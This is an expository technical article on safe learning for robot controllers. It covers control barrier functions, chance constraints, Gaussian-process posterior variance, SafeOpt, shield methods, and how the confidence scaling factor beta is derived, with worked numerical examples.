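# Gaussian-process covariance and neural-network uncertainty in safe learning

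## Safety constraints on a system that is still being learned

Safe learning is a field between control engineering and machine learning. It studies how controllers, the programs that choose a machine's commands, can keep an unknown system within safety limits while they learn about it or improve their performance on it. Most applications are in robotics. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give self-driving vehicles, aerial delivery and mobile robot arms as examples. They want guarantees for the learning period as well as for the finished controller, since a robot that breaks while it learns is expensive.

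A controller of this sort chooses an action by predicting its effects. The predictions come from a model that is still partly wrong, so the method needs an estimate of how wrong the model may be about each action. Earlier methods mostly got this estimate from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction. Neural networks handle large amounts of data better but have no built-in variance estimate. The safety problem has the same form with either model.

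### The system equation

Time runs in steps, numbered $k$. The state $x_k$ is a list of numbers that describes the system at step $k$, such as a robot's position and velocity, and the control input $u_k$ is the command the controller sends. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, write the next state as a sum of three terms:

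$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + d(x_k, u_k) + e_k$$

Here $f$ is the part the engineer knows, usually from physics, $d$ is the part nobody has modelled, and $e_k$ is random noise. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), splits its models into known and learned parts in the same way, and sets the known part to zero when the engineer knows nothing. After each step, the controller can subtract $f(x_k, u_k)$ from the state the system reached. The remainder is one noisy observation of $d$. A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and input. It combines $f$ with an estimate of $d$ fitted to these remainders.

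The unknown part can come from something as ordinary as wrong parameter values. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cart that has to balance a pole, with the wrong masses and the wrong pole length in $f$. For example, the cart's mass is set to 1.5 when the true value is 1.0. The term $d$ contains all the resulting error.

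Exploration is dangerous because the controller can learn $d$ only where it has data, and it must enter a region to collect data there. Untried manoeuvres would give it the most information, but it also predicts their outcomes least accurately. Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn that random exploration can damage a robot irreversibly before it has learned anything useful. Their own method requires an initial set of safely collected data.

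### From a safe set to a rule for actions

The engineer describes the safety limits with a function $h$ of the state $x$ and calls a state safe when $h(x) \geq 0$. For a robot near a wall, $h$ might be the distance to the wall minus the required clearance.

Checking that the current state is safe is not enough because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, some states satisfy every constraint but still lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, a car five metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. The engineer therefore needs an invariant set, one that the system can stay inside indefinitely once it is there. This is why $h$ often depends on speed. For the cart and pole, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use $h = 1 - p^2/2.5^2 - v^2/3^2$, where $p$ is the cart's position and $v$ its velocity, so the cart may move fast only near the middle of its track.

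A control barrier function is a function $h$ of this kind together with a limit on how fast it may fall. In discrete time, the form that Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed and applied to a walking robot, the condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \leq 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the safety value can fall by at most half in one step. It can approach zero but never cross it, so a system that starts safe and always meets the condition stays safe. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition becomes $h(x_{k+1}) \geq 0$, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes the controller slow down earlier. This only works if every safe state has an available input that satisfies the condition, and finding such an $h$ is hard for nonlinear systems.

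The condition mentions the true next state, which depends on the unknown $d$ and on noise that has not happened yet. So the controller cannot check it for certain before acting. The usual answer is a chance constraint, a requirement that a safety condition hold with at least a stated probability:

$$\Pr\big(h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the failure probability that the engineer will tolerate at that step, say 0.05.

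To turn this into something a computer can check, let $B$ be the predicted value of $h(x_{k+1}) - (1-\gamma)h(x_k)$ under the learned model. Suppose the true value lies within a distance $m$ of $B$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then any action with $B - m \geq 0$ meets the chance constraint. The number $m$ is the safety margin. The implication runs in one direction only, since an action that fails the test may still be safe enough. (The theorem in the 2025 paper prints the arrow the other way round, but its proof establishes this direction.)

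Suppose a robot has $h = 1.0$ metre of spare distance to a wall, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a margin of 0.2. The next value of $h$ must be at least 0.5.

| Action | Predicted next $h$ | $B$ | $B - 0.2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 | blocked |
| Medium approach | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.08 | blocked |
| Slow approach | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | permitted |

Only the margin rules out the medium approach; a controller that treated its model as exact would take it. In practice, a safety filter runs this test on each input proposed by another part of the controller and replaces any that fail with the closest input that passes.

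A margin can be too large as well as too small. If $m$ were 0.6, the robot could not stand still, because standing still gives $B = 0.5$. It would have to back away, and with an obstacle behind it, it might have no permitted move. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this failure, in which the model's uncertainty is so high that no input satisfies the filter. Most methods assume a safe backup controller for such moments, but the paper's method gathers more data on the spot.

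In simulations, leaving out the margin made safety violations far more common. Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 100 experiments on each of two systems and counted an experiment as safe only if $h$ stayed above zero through all its training episodes. With a barrier condition that made no allowance for error in the learned model, the cart and pole stayed safe in 19% of experiments and a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, in none. With a margin, the figures were 100% and 98%. The violations without a margin were small, with the lowest value of $h$ averaging −0.013 for the cart and −0.029 for the drone. This is roughly what one would expect, because a filter lets the system reach the edge of the safe set, where a slight prediction error is enough to carry it over.

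### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A delivery drone picks up a parcel of unknown mass. The mass is fixed, and thrust and acceleration data from a short flight are enough to determine it. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as relevant data arrive, is called epistemic. The drone is also subject to gusts of wind. Data from a thousand more flights would show how strong gusts tend to be, but would not predict the next one. Randomness in the system that more data cannot remove is called aleatoric uncertainty. In the system equation, uncertainty about $d$ is epistemic and the noise $e_k$ is aleatoric.

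Whether a disturbance can be learned or counts as noise depends on the information available to the model. In the quadrotor simulation, the wind is a fixed function of the drone's position, so the model can learn it like any other part of $d$. A real gust with no observable cause would count as noise.

The safety margin has to cover both epistemic uncertainty and random disturbances, because either can bring the drone too close to the wall. In *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, however, Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) put a chance constraint on a continuous-time barrier condition and state in a footnote that they treat only epistemic uncertainty, with no random disturbance acting on the system. Such a margin tends to zero as the model improves. On a real drone it would end up too small, since gusts remain after the parcel's mass is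 known.

Aleatoric uncertainty also limits what learning can achieve. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example with nothing to learn, in which the next state equals the input plus a standard normal random number and the safe states lie between −1 and 1. The best input is always zero, and even then the system leaves the safe set with a probability of over 30% at every step, so no input satisfies a chance constraint with $\alpha = 0.05$. The chance of staying inside for ten steps is about 2%.

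### One step, a whole trajectory, and the long run

"Safe with 95% probability" can mean three different things. A one-step guarantee means that at each step $k$, taken separately, the condition holds with probability at least 0.95. The chance constraint above has this form. A trajectory guarantee means that, with probability 0.95, the system stays safe throughout the whole trajectory. A long-run guarantee limits only the average failure rate, for example to about 5% of steps over a long enough run.

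The one-step version is much weaker than the trajectory version. Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulate a mobile robot in three-second episodes of 300 steps, with $\alpha = 0.05$. If the interval from $B - m$ to $B + m$ contains the true value with probability 0.95 at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that all 300 intervals do so is $0.95^{300}$, or about 2 in 10 million.

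Assuming independence is convenient but probably wrong, because a model that misestimates the drone's mass at one step will misestimate it at the next. The union bound, the standard tool that doesn't require independence, adds up the failure probabilities. Here it gives an upper limit of 300 × 0.05 = 15 on the probability of at least one miss, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the form of dependence is unknown, the probability that all 300 intervals hold could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

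*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which per-step safety probabilities can be multiplied. If at every safe state the controller's input meets the barrier condition with probability at least $1-\delta$, and fresh noise from a fixed distribution arrives at each step, then the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. To guarantee 95% over 300 steps, $\delta$ has to be about 0.00017, or one failure in nearly 6,000 steps. An engineer who has seen a few hundred prediction errors can hardly know how large an error that rare would be. The proof also assumes that the disturbances are random and fresh at each step, so it does not automatically apply to a learned model, whose error about $d$ can persist from one step to the next.

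The engineer also has to choose a finite time horizon, because a system under unbounded disturbances eventually leaves any bounded set with probability 1, as *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) argues that when the length of the task isn't known in advance, a single joint constraint over the whole trajectory is preferable to separate constraints at each time.

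Long-run guarantees are weaker because they limit the average rate of violations but not their timing. If a robot may violate a constraint in five per cent of 300 steps, all 15 violations could come in a row as it rounds its one difficult corner. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward, uses a related form that limits the expected total cost of violations. Brunke and colleagues place that form in the lowest of their three levels of safety, below per-step probabilities and hard constraints.

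Published results sometimes blur these distinctions. The 2026 paper sets $\alpha = 0.02$ and presents its shares of safe experiments, 100% and 98%, as within that failure probability. The results are good, but $\alpha$ applies to single steps and each experiment contains many episodes of many steps, so the agreement between 98% and $1-\alpha$ is a coincidence.

Those results also look far better than one would expect from 2 in 10 million, mainly because the true value can fall outside the interval without the robot leaving the safe set. In the table's slow approach, the predicted next value is 0.75 and the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.95. If the true value is 1.0, it is outside the interval, but the robot is safer than predicted. A true value of 0.52 is also outside the interval, and the barrier condition still holds. At 0.45 the barrier condition fails, but the robot has 45 centimetres to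 spare. It leaves the safe set only if the prediction is too high by more than 0.75, nearly four times the margin. Mestres and colleagues rely on the same fact in their proof. From a safe state, meeting the barrier condition implies $h \geq 0$ at the next step, but $h \geq 0$ can also hold when the condition is not met.

The 2025 simulations covered 150,000 steps for each type of model, in 10 learning processes of 50 episodes each. Intervals that missed at the nominal 5% rate would have missed about 7,500 times, but the paper reports no collisions. The barrier condition leaves the least room for error near the edge of the safe set. At $h = 0.02$ it requires $h$ to be at least 0.01 at the next step, so an error one centimetre larger than the margin can take the robot out of the safe set.

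### The size of the margin

The discussion so far has treated the margin $m$ as given. Even if the engineer knows the standard deviation of the quantity that $B$ predicts, the margin she needs depends on what she assumes about the distribution of the errors. Suppose that in the wall example the standard deviation is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the errors are normally distributed, a margin of 0.16 is enough, and the robot may take the slow approach. If she assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, Cantelli's inequality, which Mestres and colleagues use, requires a margin of 0.44, and the filter blocks the slow approach.

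When the model is learned, the standard deviation of its error is also unknown. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) took the uncertainty from a Gaussian process, as did Khojasteh and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that this ties the safety constraint to one class of model, when deep networks and some others do not directly output their uncertainty. They use conformal prediction, which builds the margin from a model's past errors and works with any model. A margin $m$ from any of these sources goes into the same inequality, $B - m \geq 0$, which protects the robot only if $m$ bounds the error as often as claimed.

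## What the posterior covariance of a Gaussian process measures

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. If one picks any finite number of inputs, the function's values at those inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two things define the process. One is a mean function, which engineers usually set to zero. The other is the kernel $k(x,x')$, which is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and at $x'$. Choosing a kernel amounts to assuming how similar the function is at neighbouring inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

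$$k(x,x') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The prior variance $a^2$ is the uncertainty about the function at any one input before data arrive. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can vary. The function's values are nearly equal at inputs much closer together than $\ell$ and nearly independent at inputs several length scales apart.

Suppose an engineer measures an unknown function $g$ at inputs $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and gets readings $y_1, \dots, y_t$, each with independent normal noise of variance $s^2$. For a dynamics model, $g$ is the unmodelled part $d$ of the system equation. Gaussian-process regression conditions the prior distribution on these readings. With a zero prior mean, the result, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give in equivalent notation, is again a Gaussian process, with

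$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^T (K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$k_{\text{post}}(x,x') = k(x,x') - \mathbf{k}(x)^T (K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x')$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of readings, $K$ is the table of kernel values between the measured inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each measured input. The posterior mean $\mu(x)$ is the prediction, a weighted sum of the readings. The posterior covariance $k_{\text{post}}(x,x')$ describes how the remaining errors at $x$ and $x'$ vary together. When $x' = x$, it equals the posterior variance, $\sigma^2(x) = k_{\text{post}}(x,x)$. Safe learning methods mostly use the square root of this variance, $\sigma(x)$.

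The formula for the posterior covariance contains the measured inputs, the kernel and the assumed noise variance, but not the readings $\mathbf{y}$, which appear only in the formula for the mean. So once the engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise variance, she can compute the posterior variance from her choice of inputs alone, before taking any readings.

In the previous section's terms, $\sigma(x)$ is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It measures the spread of the functions that are still plausible given the prior and the data, and does not include future random disturbances to the system.

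### One reading and two length scales

Suppose an input $x$ is safe when $g(x) \geq 0$. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the engineer has one reading, $y = 1$ at $x = 0$. She wants to know whether she may try $x = 0.5$. She permits an input if the posterior mean minus $\beta = 2$ posterior standard deviations is at least zero. The theory behind the value of the scaling factor $\beta$ comes later.

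With a length scale of 1, the kernel value between 0 and 0.5 is $\exp(-0.125) = 0.8825$. The mean is therefore $0.8825/1.01 = 0.874$, and the posterior variance is $1 - 0.8825^2/1.01 = 0.229$. The table shows the mean and variance for length scales of 1 and 2, each with the original reading and with a reading of 5.

| Length scale | Reading at 0 | Mean at 0.5 | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Result |
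|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.874 | 0.478 | −0.083 | refused |
| 2 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.264 | 0.431 | allowed |
| 1 | 5 | 4.369 | 0.478 | 3.412 | allowed |
| 2 | 5 | 4.798 | 0.264 | 4.269 | allowed |

The first two rows have the same data and differ only in length scale, but the length scale determines whether the robot may go to 0.5. We cannot tell from the data which length scale is right. With a single reading, the table $K$ has one entry, the prior variance, which does not depend on the length scale, so the reading is equally probable under both. The robot may go to 0.5 in the second row only because of an assumption about smoothness.

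The last two rows have the same standard deviations as the first two. Under the prior, a reading of 5 is about five standard deviations from zero, which is good evidence that the prior variance is too small. The formula for the posterior variance doesn't use the values of the readings, so this evidence doesn't change the result.

Far from the data, the model returns to the prior. At $x = 3$, with a length scale of 1, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1.00, so the rule rejects the input. The standard deviation grows with distance from the data but never exceeds the prior standard deviation. Setting $a$ too low therefore makes the margins too small everywhere, including where there are no measurements.

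### Readings that contradict the kernel

With the length scale still at 2 and the first reading's value still 1, adding a second reading at $x = 1$ reduces the standard deviation at 0.5 from 0.264 to 0.085. The reduction is the same whether the second reading's value is 1, which fits the kernel well, or −1, which fits poorly because a change of 2 between those two inputs is a four-standard-deviation event under this kernel.

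This can be unsafe. With readings of 1 and −1, the lower bound at $x = 0.25$ is 0.30, and the rule allows that input. But if the true function is a step that drops from 1 to −1 at $x = 0.2$, both readings are accurate and the true value at 0.25 is −1, about 17 posterior standard deviations below the prediction. The second reading should have made the engineer less confident about the function between the two inputs, but the formula narrowed the interval.

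All this holds for a fixed kernel. In practice, engineers often refit the length scale and the variances as data arrive, usually by choosing the values that make the readings most probable, and the readings then affect the posterior variance indirectly. In this example, a length scale of 1 makes the two readings about 130 times as probable as a length scale of 2 does, and switching to it raises the standard deviation at 0.5 from 0.085 to 0.191. But refitting can help only after the contradicting reading has been taken. It also complicates the theory. Fiedler and colleagues keep these parameters fixed in their analysis, as is common in the field, and note that guarantees for parameters adapted as data arrive are only slowly emerging.

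### SafeOpt

In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses the posterior standard deviation in a rule for safe experiments. It searches for the input that maximizes an unknown function $g$ while trying to avoid inputs where $g$ is below a threshold $c$. In controller tuning, for example, the input is a setting of the controller's parameters and $g$ is the controller's measured performance. Fiedler and colleagues also mention deep brain stimulation as an application.

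SafeOpt starts from a set $S_0$ of inputs that the engineer already knows to be safe, and from a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast $g$ can change per unit of distance. At each round $t$ it computes the interval $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$ for every input on a finite list and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that input. The ends of the result are $\text{low}_t(x)$ and $\text{up}_t(x)$. Because of the intersection, the bounds can tighten but never loosen, and an input that has once qualified as safe stays qualified. The new safe set is

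$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' : \text{low}_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \geq c\}$$

SafeOpt uses the standard deviation only at an input $x$ already in the safe set, through $\text{low}_t(x)$, and uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ to extend that bound to the candidate $x'$. In the earlier example, the mean at $x = 0$ is 0.990 and the standard deviation is 0.0995 for either length scale, so the lower bound there is 0.791. If $L = 1$ and $c = 0$, SafeOpt admits every input within a distance of 0.79, including 0.5. If $L = 2$, the distance falls to 0.40. The length scale no longer matters for this first step, but the engineer has to be right about $L$. Some popular variants leave out the Lipschitz constant when they compute the safe set, so they depend on the interval at the candidate itself, as in the table above.

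SafeOpt chooses its next experiment from two groups of safe inputs. The first are the possible maximisers, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. The second are the possible expanders, where a reading as high as $\text{up}_t(x)$ would bring at least one new input into the safe set. The algorithm picks the input with the widest interval across both groups. A large standard deviation therefore keeps an input from being used to extend the safe set, but also makes it a priority for measurement.

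### Margins for learned dynamics

A SafeOpt trial evaluates a function once, for example by completing one flight with one set of controller parameters. The algorithm has no model of how the state changes from step to step. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of interval in a dynamics model. It defines safety through a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum above its resting point. If every step from a state with $v(x)$ below some level lowers $v$, a system that starts below that level stays below it and eventually reaches the goal. These starting states form a region of attraction.

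The next state is uncertain, so the method requires an upper bound on the next value of $v$ to be low enough. With one batch of data, the condition at each point of a grid over the region is

$$v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < v(x) - L_{\Delta}\tau$$

Here $\mu(x,u)$ is the predicted next state, including the known model's contribution, and $\sigma(x,u)$ is the sum of the posterior standard deviations of its components. Multiplying by $L_v$, a Lipschitz constant of $v$, converts a bound on the error in the state into a bound on the error in $v$. The last term, with grid spacing $\tau$ and another Lipschitz constant $L_\Delta$, accounts for the states between grid points.

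The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The known model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the estimated region of attraction had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The controller was a small neural network, and only the dynamics model was a Gaussian process. Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the value from their theory made learning too slow. They acknowledge that the condition then holds with high probability for each state, but not jointly for all states.

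Safety does not require $v$ to decrease at every step. A control barrier function $h$ is allowed to decrease inside the safe set, and Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017) use this freedom in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*. They compare the best quadratic Lyapunov function with the best quadratic barrier function for a two-dimensional system with known dynamics. Based on their formulas, the barrier function's safe region is about 65% larger in area.

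Their system runs in continuous time, where the barrier condition limits the rate of change of $h$ to no less than $-\gamma h(x)$. If $F(x,u)$ is the known part of the dynamics, the constraint on the input is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(F(x,u) + \mu(x)\big) + \gamma h(x) - \beta\,|\nabla h(x)|\,\sigma(x) \geq 0$$

This is again the inequality $B - m \geq 0$, with the last term as the safety margin $m$. Here the standard deviation is multiplied by the slope of $h$ at the current state, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues' condition uses an upper limit on the slope of $v$. Model uncertainty therefore adds little to the margin where $h$ is nearly flat. The unknown part of the dynamics in this paper depends on the state but not on the input, so the margin is constant while the controller chooses $u$. $F$ is linear in $u$ apart from a constant, so the whole constraint is too. Finding the permitted input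 closest to the desired one is then a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Wang and colleagues also use $\sigma$ to choose where to explore. The controller flies towards the most uncertain state inside the current safe region while the constraint corrects its inputs, then takes a measurement and enlarges the region. They quote 95.5% confidence for $\beta = 2$ and 99.7% for $\beta = 3$. These are the usual figures for a single normal variable, but their lemma applies them to the whole state space at once, which needs a larger $\beta$.

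*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* applied the combination of Gaussian processes and barrier functions to reinforcement learning, also using a quadratic programme to choose the input.

All of these constraints look one step or one instant ahead. Predictive control plans several steps, carries out the first and then plans again. In Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues' *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), the prediction for each future step is an ellipsoid that should contain the state. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the method moves it according to a linear approximation of the known model plus the Gaussian process's mean, and then enlarges it to cover an error in each state component of up to

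$$\beta\,\sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla}r^2 + L_g r$$

where $\bar z$ combines the centre of the current ellipsoid with the planned input and $r$ is the greatest distance from the centre to the ellipsoid's edge. The first term is the error of the Gaussian process at the centre. The second covers the curvature of the known model, and the third covers how much the unknown part can change between the centre and the edge. At the first step the controller knows the state exactly, so $r = 0$ and only $\beta\sigma$ remains.

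A straight wall gives a constraint of the form $a^T x \leq b$. The plan satisfies it if

$$a^T p + \sqrt{a^T Q\, a} \leq b$$

for every predicted ellipsoid, where $p$ is its centre and $Q$ is the matrix that describes its size and shape. The standard deviation affects this inequality only through $Q$. A more uncertain model gives a larger ellipsoid, and the whole of it must fit on the safe side of the wall.

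The last ellipsoid must lie inside an invariant set for which the engineer already has a backup controller. If the planner finds no acceptable plan at some step, the robot keeps following the previous one, which ends in that set. The drawback is that ellipsoids tend to grow over a long plan, a problem studied in a separate literature.

### Why engineers chose Gaussian processes

The methods above could in principle have used other models. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that their safety result needs only a model whose error stays within $\beta\sigma$ with high probability. They use Gaussian processes for the second half of their theory, which shows that the safe region will keep growing until it reaches a stated limit. It is often unclear, they write, whether the intervals of general statistical models shrink fast enough, but one can bound how fast a Gaussian process's uncertainty falls as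 data come in if the unknown function is smooth enough relative to the kernel. The same assumption gives an explicit formula for $\beta$, and the next section examines how far one can rely on it.

The formulas are also convenient because the same matrix calculation gives both the mean and the standard deviation, with no separate procedure for estimating uncertainty. The variance does not depend on the readings, so it does not change in response to contradicting data, but this also lets a controller calculate how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty before moving to take it. Koller and colleagues use this in their pendulum simulation, where the planner looks for the largest standard deviation among the states from which it can still return to safety.

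A robot starting safe learning has only the readings it could collect inside a small initial region. Koller and colleagues began with 25. With so few readings, the model must be able to predict near them and widen its interval away from them. The posterior variance does this automatically with the squared exponential kernel, which is a sensible default for exploration, since a robot that has never left the middle of its track gets a large margin near the ends. The size of the margin depends on the length scale, as in the table.

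### A recovery-based shield from 2026

Control engineers still use Gaussian processes for this purpose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a neural network to choose actions and put a safety filter, called a shield, between the network and the system. The shield replaces each rejected action with a backup action.

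The engineer supplies a simple linear backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller keeps the system safe. When the network proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action once and then followed the backup controller for up to $N$ steps. The Gaussian processes give a mean $\mu(t)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(t)$ for the state at each step, and the shield draws an ellipsoid around each mean. If every ellipsoid lies inside the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts. For a lower limit $a_i$ on the state's $i$-th component, the check is

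$$\mu_i(t) - z\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}(t)} \geq a_i$$

so the standard deviation enters as directly as it did in the one-reading example, with $z$ in the place of $\beta$. The covariance here includes noise and disturbances as well as lack of data.

Closed-form formulas matter even more for this shield than for the earlier methods because it works with very small failure probabilities. With the Gaussian formula, a smaller failure probability requires a larger $z$ but no extra computation. The alternative is to simulate many random trajectories and count the failures. By the formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite, certifying a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per check with 99% confidence then needs about 46,000 failure-free trajectories. (They give this number for 1 in 100,000, where their formula requires ten times as many.)

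The tests of the shield covered ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. At the end of training, its safety probability was 1.000 on every task. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods that limit only the average rate of violations were less safe on most tasks. On a version of the cart and pole that rewards movement at a set speed, for instance, their safety probabilities were 0.980 and 0.811. Safety came with a lower return on that task, where the shielded learner's return was 31 and the other two methods' returns were 152 and 171. Two earlier shields, which use the exact dynamics and ran without noise, were also perfectly safe and had returns of 43 and 65.

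The figure of 1.000 applies only to the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early on, while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated. This is a serious qualification for safe learning, because the robot most needs protection early in training, when it has learned the least.

Another of the ten results provides little information about the learned model. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables has to hop forward without falling. The shield overrode the network at every step, so the backup controller ran the robot throughout and collected the maximum reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the size of its invariant set. Whatever the cause, a margin that blocks every learned action keeps the robot safe only by preventing the network from controlling it.

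Besides the backup controller and its invariant set, their proof assumes smooth dynamics, Gaussian processes whose errors stay within a suitable bound, and predicted states that follow a nearly normal distribution. They checked the last assumption with statistical tests on simulated trajectories. Most of the cart-and-pole steps they list passed, but on the first obstacle-avoidance task every step from the twelfth to the twentieth failed the test for skewness. They regard the distributions as broadly normal, which may be good enough for the middle of a distribution, but the shield relies on the tails.

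The shield also makes its ellipsoids too small, because it takes $z$ from the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives about 3.7 for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The cart and pole have four state variables, and in four dimensions an ellipsoid of that radius contains only 99.2% of a normal distribution, so the state falls outside it about 80 times as often as intended. The error does little harm for a limit on one variable, such as the angle of the pole, because the check uses only that variable's standard deviation, and the one-variable $z$ is correct for a single limit at a single step. It matters more when the last ellipsoid has to fit inside an invariant set with many sides.

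## When the covariance fails to bound the error

The margins in the previous section all depend on a scaling factor $\beta$ multiplied by the posterior standard deviation, often with $\beta = 2$. Such a margin protects the robot only if the true function $g$ satisfies

$$|g(x) - \mu(x)| \leq \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

The claim that this inequality holds with 95% probability can mean two different things, and safety needs the stricter one.

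### Credible intervals and frequentist bounds

A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability under the posterior distribution. For a Gaussian process, $\mu(x) \pm 2\sigma(x)$ is a 95% credible interval for the function's value at one input. If we drew many functions from the prior, took noisy readings from each and computed the interval for each, the interval would contain the true value for about 95% of the functions.

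A frequentist bound applies to one fixed, unknown function, and only the noise in the readings is random. Fiedler and colleagues state what SafeOpt needs in this form:

$$\Pr\big(|g(x)-\mu_t(x)| \leq \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t \geq 1\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

Here $t$ is the number of readings so far and $\delta$ is the failure probability for the whole experiment. A robot has only one set of dynamics, so an interval that is wrong for those dynamics doesn't help, even if it would have been right for most other robots.

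In the earlier example, with one reading at $x = 0$ and a length scale of 1, suppose the true function equals 1 at $x = 0$. The 95% interval at $x = 0.5$ is then about 0.87 ± 0.96, and noise in the reading moves its centre by only about 0.09. If the engineer repeats the experiment many times, the interval will almost always contain the true value at $x = 0.5$ if that value is 0.9, and almost always miss it if it is −0.5. The prior allows both functions, and the 95% is the average coverage over all the functions it allows, weighted by their prior probability.

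Each credible interval also covers only one input, whereas SafeOpt compares bounds at every input on its list. The probability that all the intervals hold is lower than the probability that a given one holds, as with the steps of a trajectory. The bounds must also hold after every model update, even though the algorithm chooses inputs based on earlier readings.

### The formulas for beta

A bound for one fixed function has to exclude functions that swing wildly between the readings. The usual theory does this with the RKHS norm, written $\|g\|_k$, which measures how rough $g$ is relative to the kernel $k$. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, together with certain limits of such sums. If $g(x) = \sum_i c_i\,k(x, z_i)$, then

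$$\|g\|_k^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_i c_j\, k(z_i, z_j)$$

With a prior variance of 1, a function that equals 1 anywhere has a norm of at least 1. Fast changes raise the norm. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 2, a function that equals 1 at $x=0$ and −1 at $x=1$ has a norm of at least 4.1. If it makes the same drop within a distance of 0.05, its norm is at least 80.

Srinivas and colleagues published the first bound of the form $\beta\sigma$ in 2010, and the original SafeOpt paper used it. Most later analyses use the factor that Chowdhury and Gopalan derived in 2017:

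$$\beta = \|g\|_k + R\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$

The number $R$ describes the size of the noise. $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain, the most information about the function that the readings could have provided if the engineer had placed them as well as possible. It is hard to compute, and because it describes the best possible placement, it makes the bound wider than the actual data require. The theorem also requires the regression's assumed noise variance to be at least 1.

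A better factor follows from results in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. With $s^2$ for the noise variance used in the regression and $K$ for the table of kernel values between the measured inputs, it is

$$\beta = \|g\|_k + \frac{R}{s}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{\det(I + K/s^2)^{1/2}}{\delta}\right)}$$

A computer can evaluate everything here except the norm. (Fiedler and colleagues print the formula without the power 1/2, but the next line of their paper is correct only with it. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, include it in their derivation. The misprint makes $\beta$ larger, so it costs performance but not safety.)

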